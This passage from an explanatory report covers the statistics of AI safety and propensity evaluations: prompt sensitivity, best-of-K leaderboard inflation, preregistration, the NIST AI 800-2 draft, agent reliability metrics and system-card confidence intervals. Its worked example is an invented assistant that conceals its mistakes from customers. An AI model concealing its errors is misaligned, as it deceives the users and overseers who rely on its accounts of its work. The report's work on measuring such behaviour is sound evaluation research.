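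Writing a better prompt offers little protection. A prompt's level of detail and use of worked examples explained almost none of the variation in risk. Wording may still affect the labels, but neither detail nor examples made a prompt reliably safer, so an analyst can't know in advance which wording will mislead.

The benefit from choosing the best of several attempts also has a formula. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* gives the expected inflation from reporting the best of $K$ attempts as

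$$E[\max(Z_1,\dots,Z_K)] \times \sigma_{\text{pipeline}}$$

Here each $Z$ is a draw from a standard bell curve, and $\sigma_{\text{pipeline}}$ is the standard deviation of the measurement noise. For 27 attempts, the first factor is about 2. Earlier research had documented 27 private variants of Llama 4 on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard before launch, and only the best score was published. For a leaderboard that used one judge model and one wording, Messing projects that 27 attempts would add 41 points on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. Averaging over three judges and five wordings would cut the gain to 7 points.

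The main defense against choosing a result afterward is preregistration, which means publishing the plan before collecting the data. For a disposition, the plan should fix the prompts, their weights, the judge and its instructions, the rules for excluding answers, and the headline figure. Baumann and colleagues recommend registering every configuration and reporting all the results. Registering a single configuration would also prevent analysts from choosing the result afterward, but that configuration could still be misleading. Publishing all the results lets readers see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of configuration. Neither rule stops an analyst from running private pilots first and registering whatever worked.

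Human labels help with errors that all the configurations share. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, Baumann and colleagues found false differences about 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 40% when they mixed human and model labels without a correction. Statistical corrections brought false positives down to the intended level but missed up to 60 percentage points more of the real differences. Hand-checking a random sample of the judge's verdicts is therefore worthwhile in a test of concealment, although a small sample won't settle a close comparison.

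### Official guidance

No official standard yet covers reports of this kind. The closest is NIST's draft AI 800-2, on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary and invites comments until March 31, 2026. The draft focuses on capabilities, though NIST says many of the practices also apply to other properties of a model's behavior.

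Much of the worked report would fit the advice in the NIST AI 800-2 draft. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that the draft recommends giving confidence intervals or standard errors and not generalizing beyond what a benchmark covers. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) reports that the draft also suggests evaluators "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results". For the invented data, the item-level results would be the list of ten rates. The draft notes that a statistical analysis may not account for variation in prompt format, and it lists measuring worst-case behavior as an emerging practice.

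The Princeton researchers object that the draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They would make repeated runs a basic requirement and have evaluators report how much results vary between runs of the same task, how performance changes when the prompt changes, and how severe the worst failures are. This is good advice for anyone who wants to know whether a failure will recur. But new prompts usually reduce the error in an estimate of average propensity more than repeated runs do, so requiring five runs of every task could waste part of a small budget.

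NAAIMES's July 2026 guide, which builds on the NIST draft, explicitly excludes propensity evaluations and the interpretation of results. Its rule for evaluators who refine a test as they go would still help here. They should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. With such a log, a reader could see how many versions of a scenario the experimenter had tried before the behavior appeared.

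### Reliability scores for agents

The Princeton group has also proposed 12 reliability metrics of its own. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) apply them to 15 models on two benchmarks, one of general assistant tasks and one of customer service. They ran each task five times and wrote five paraphrases of it. Most models performed well despite simulated technical faults, but their sensitivity to paraphrases varied substantially.

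Two of the metrics bear directly on variation across runs and prompts:

$$\text{outcome consistency} = 1-4\,\overline{s(1-s)}, \qquad \text{prompt robustness} = \min\left(\frac{\text{accuracy on paraphrases}}{\text{accuracy on original prompts}},\,1\right)$$

Here $s$ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeds at a task, and the bar means an average over all tasks. Outcome consistency is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails at each task, and 0 if it succeeds in half its runs at every task. If disclosure counts as success, the first invented assistant scores 0.73. An assistant that concealed every mistake would score 1, so consistency is useful only alongside the disclosure rate. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can be consistent and still pursue goals its user doesn't share.

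Prompt robustness compares two averages, so it misses changes that cancel out. If paraphrasing turned ten successes into failures and ten failures into successes, the score would still be 1. Faghih and colleagues found many such changes in individual answers. For a disposition, the spread of rates within each paraphrase set would be more informative.

Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an average can hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1%. But their safety score has a similar weakness. It is 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its average severity. An agent with a 1% chance of the most severe violation gets 0.99, and so does one with a 4% chance of a violation a quarter as severe. Rabanser and colleagues also report probability and severity separately, and a company should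 look at those first.

### What system cards disclose

Developers publish most of their safety test results in system cards. In its August 2025 card for GPT-5, OpenAI computed the intervals by resampling the model's attempts at each problem and warned that this "can lead to overly tight confidence intervals", as Messing points out. Resampling attempts treats the problems as fixed, so for the invented data it would give an interval of about 8% to 12%, compared with 3% to 20% from the bootstrap over prompts. Many readers will take the narrower interval as a claim about the assistant in general.

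The traffic-based rates in OpenAI's 2026 card for GPT-5.5 are an improvement because they refer to a stated population of prompts, but a single rate doesn't show whether the failures are spread across many prompts or concentrated in a few.

A developer could resample the prompts that produced the behavior to find out how often each one does. If the behavior appears in 10 of 100,000 simulated answers, each to a different prompt, taking 20 new answers to each of those 10 prompts adds only 200 answers.

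### When fuller reporting is worth the cost

Once the answers have been collected, reporting all ten rates requires no further testing. Publishing the prompts is riskier, because developers could train on them and attackers could copy the worst ones. A report can instead describe the situations in general terms and share the exact text with an outside auditor.

Collecting new data costs more, and the money is best spent on data that could change the decision. Suppose the company will release the first invented assistant only if it conceals fewer than 5% of mistakes in use. The estimate of 3.9% meets this condition, but its 95% interval, which accounts only for sampling error, runs from about 2% to 6%. The estimate also assumes that situations 9 and 10 make up 2% of use. If their true share is above 5.2%, the estimate rises above 5%.

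The company can easily check what share of conversations fall into situations 9 and 10 by classifying past conversations. If 20 out of 1,000 do, the 95% interval for the share is about 1% to 3%, well below 5.2%. Nearly all the remaining sampling error comes from the eight common situations, where the judge found only 13 concealed mistakes in 400 answers. The company should therefore add new prompts for those eight, even though situations 9 and 10 look more alarming. The new prompts would also show whether the single prompt used for each situation was representative.

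Additional judges are worth paying for at first, but in Messing's analysis of a safety benchmark, the gains from adding them leveled off beyond roughly 1,000 calls to the models. That is a small expense for a large developer, but NAAIMES points out that outside evaluators often have few resources. It leaves open whether cheaper versions of a test count as good practice.

With the list of rates, the company can sometimes find a better option than releasing or delaying the assistant. For example, it could release the assistant but have a person review its work in situations 9 and 10. Rabanser and colleagues argue more generally that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy, because a person who checks a less autonomous agent's output can catch failures before they do damage.

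A report doesn't always need an average. If the company's rule is that the assistant must never conceal a mistake with a customer's bank account, one confirmed case is enough to block the release.
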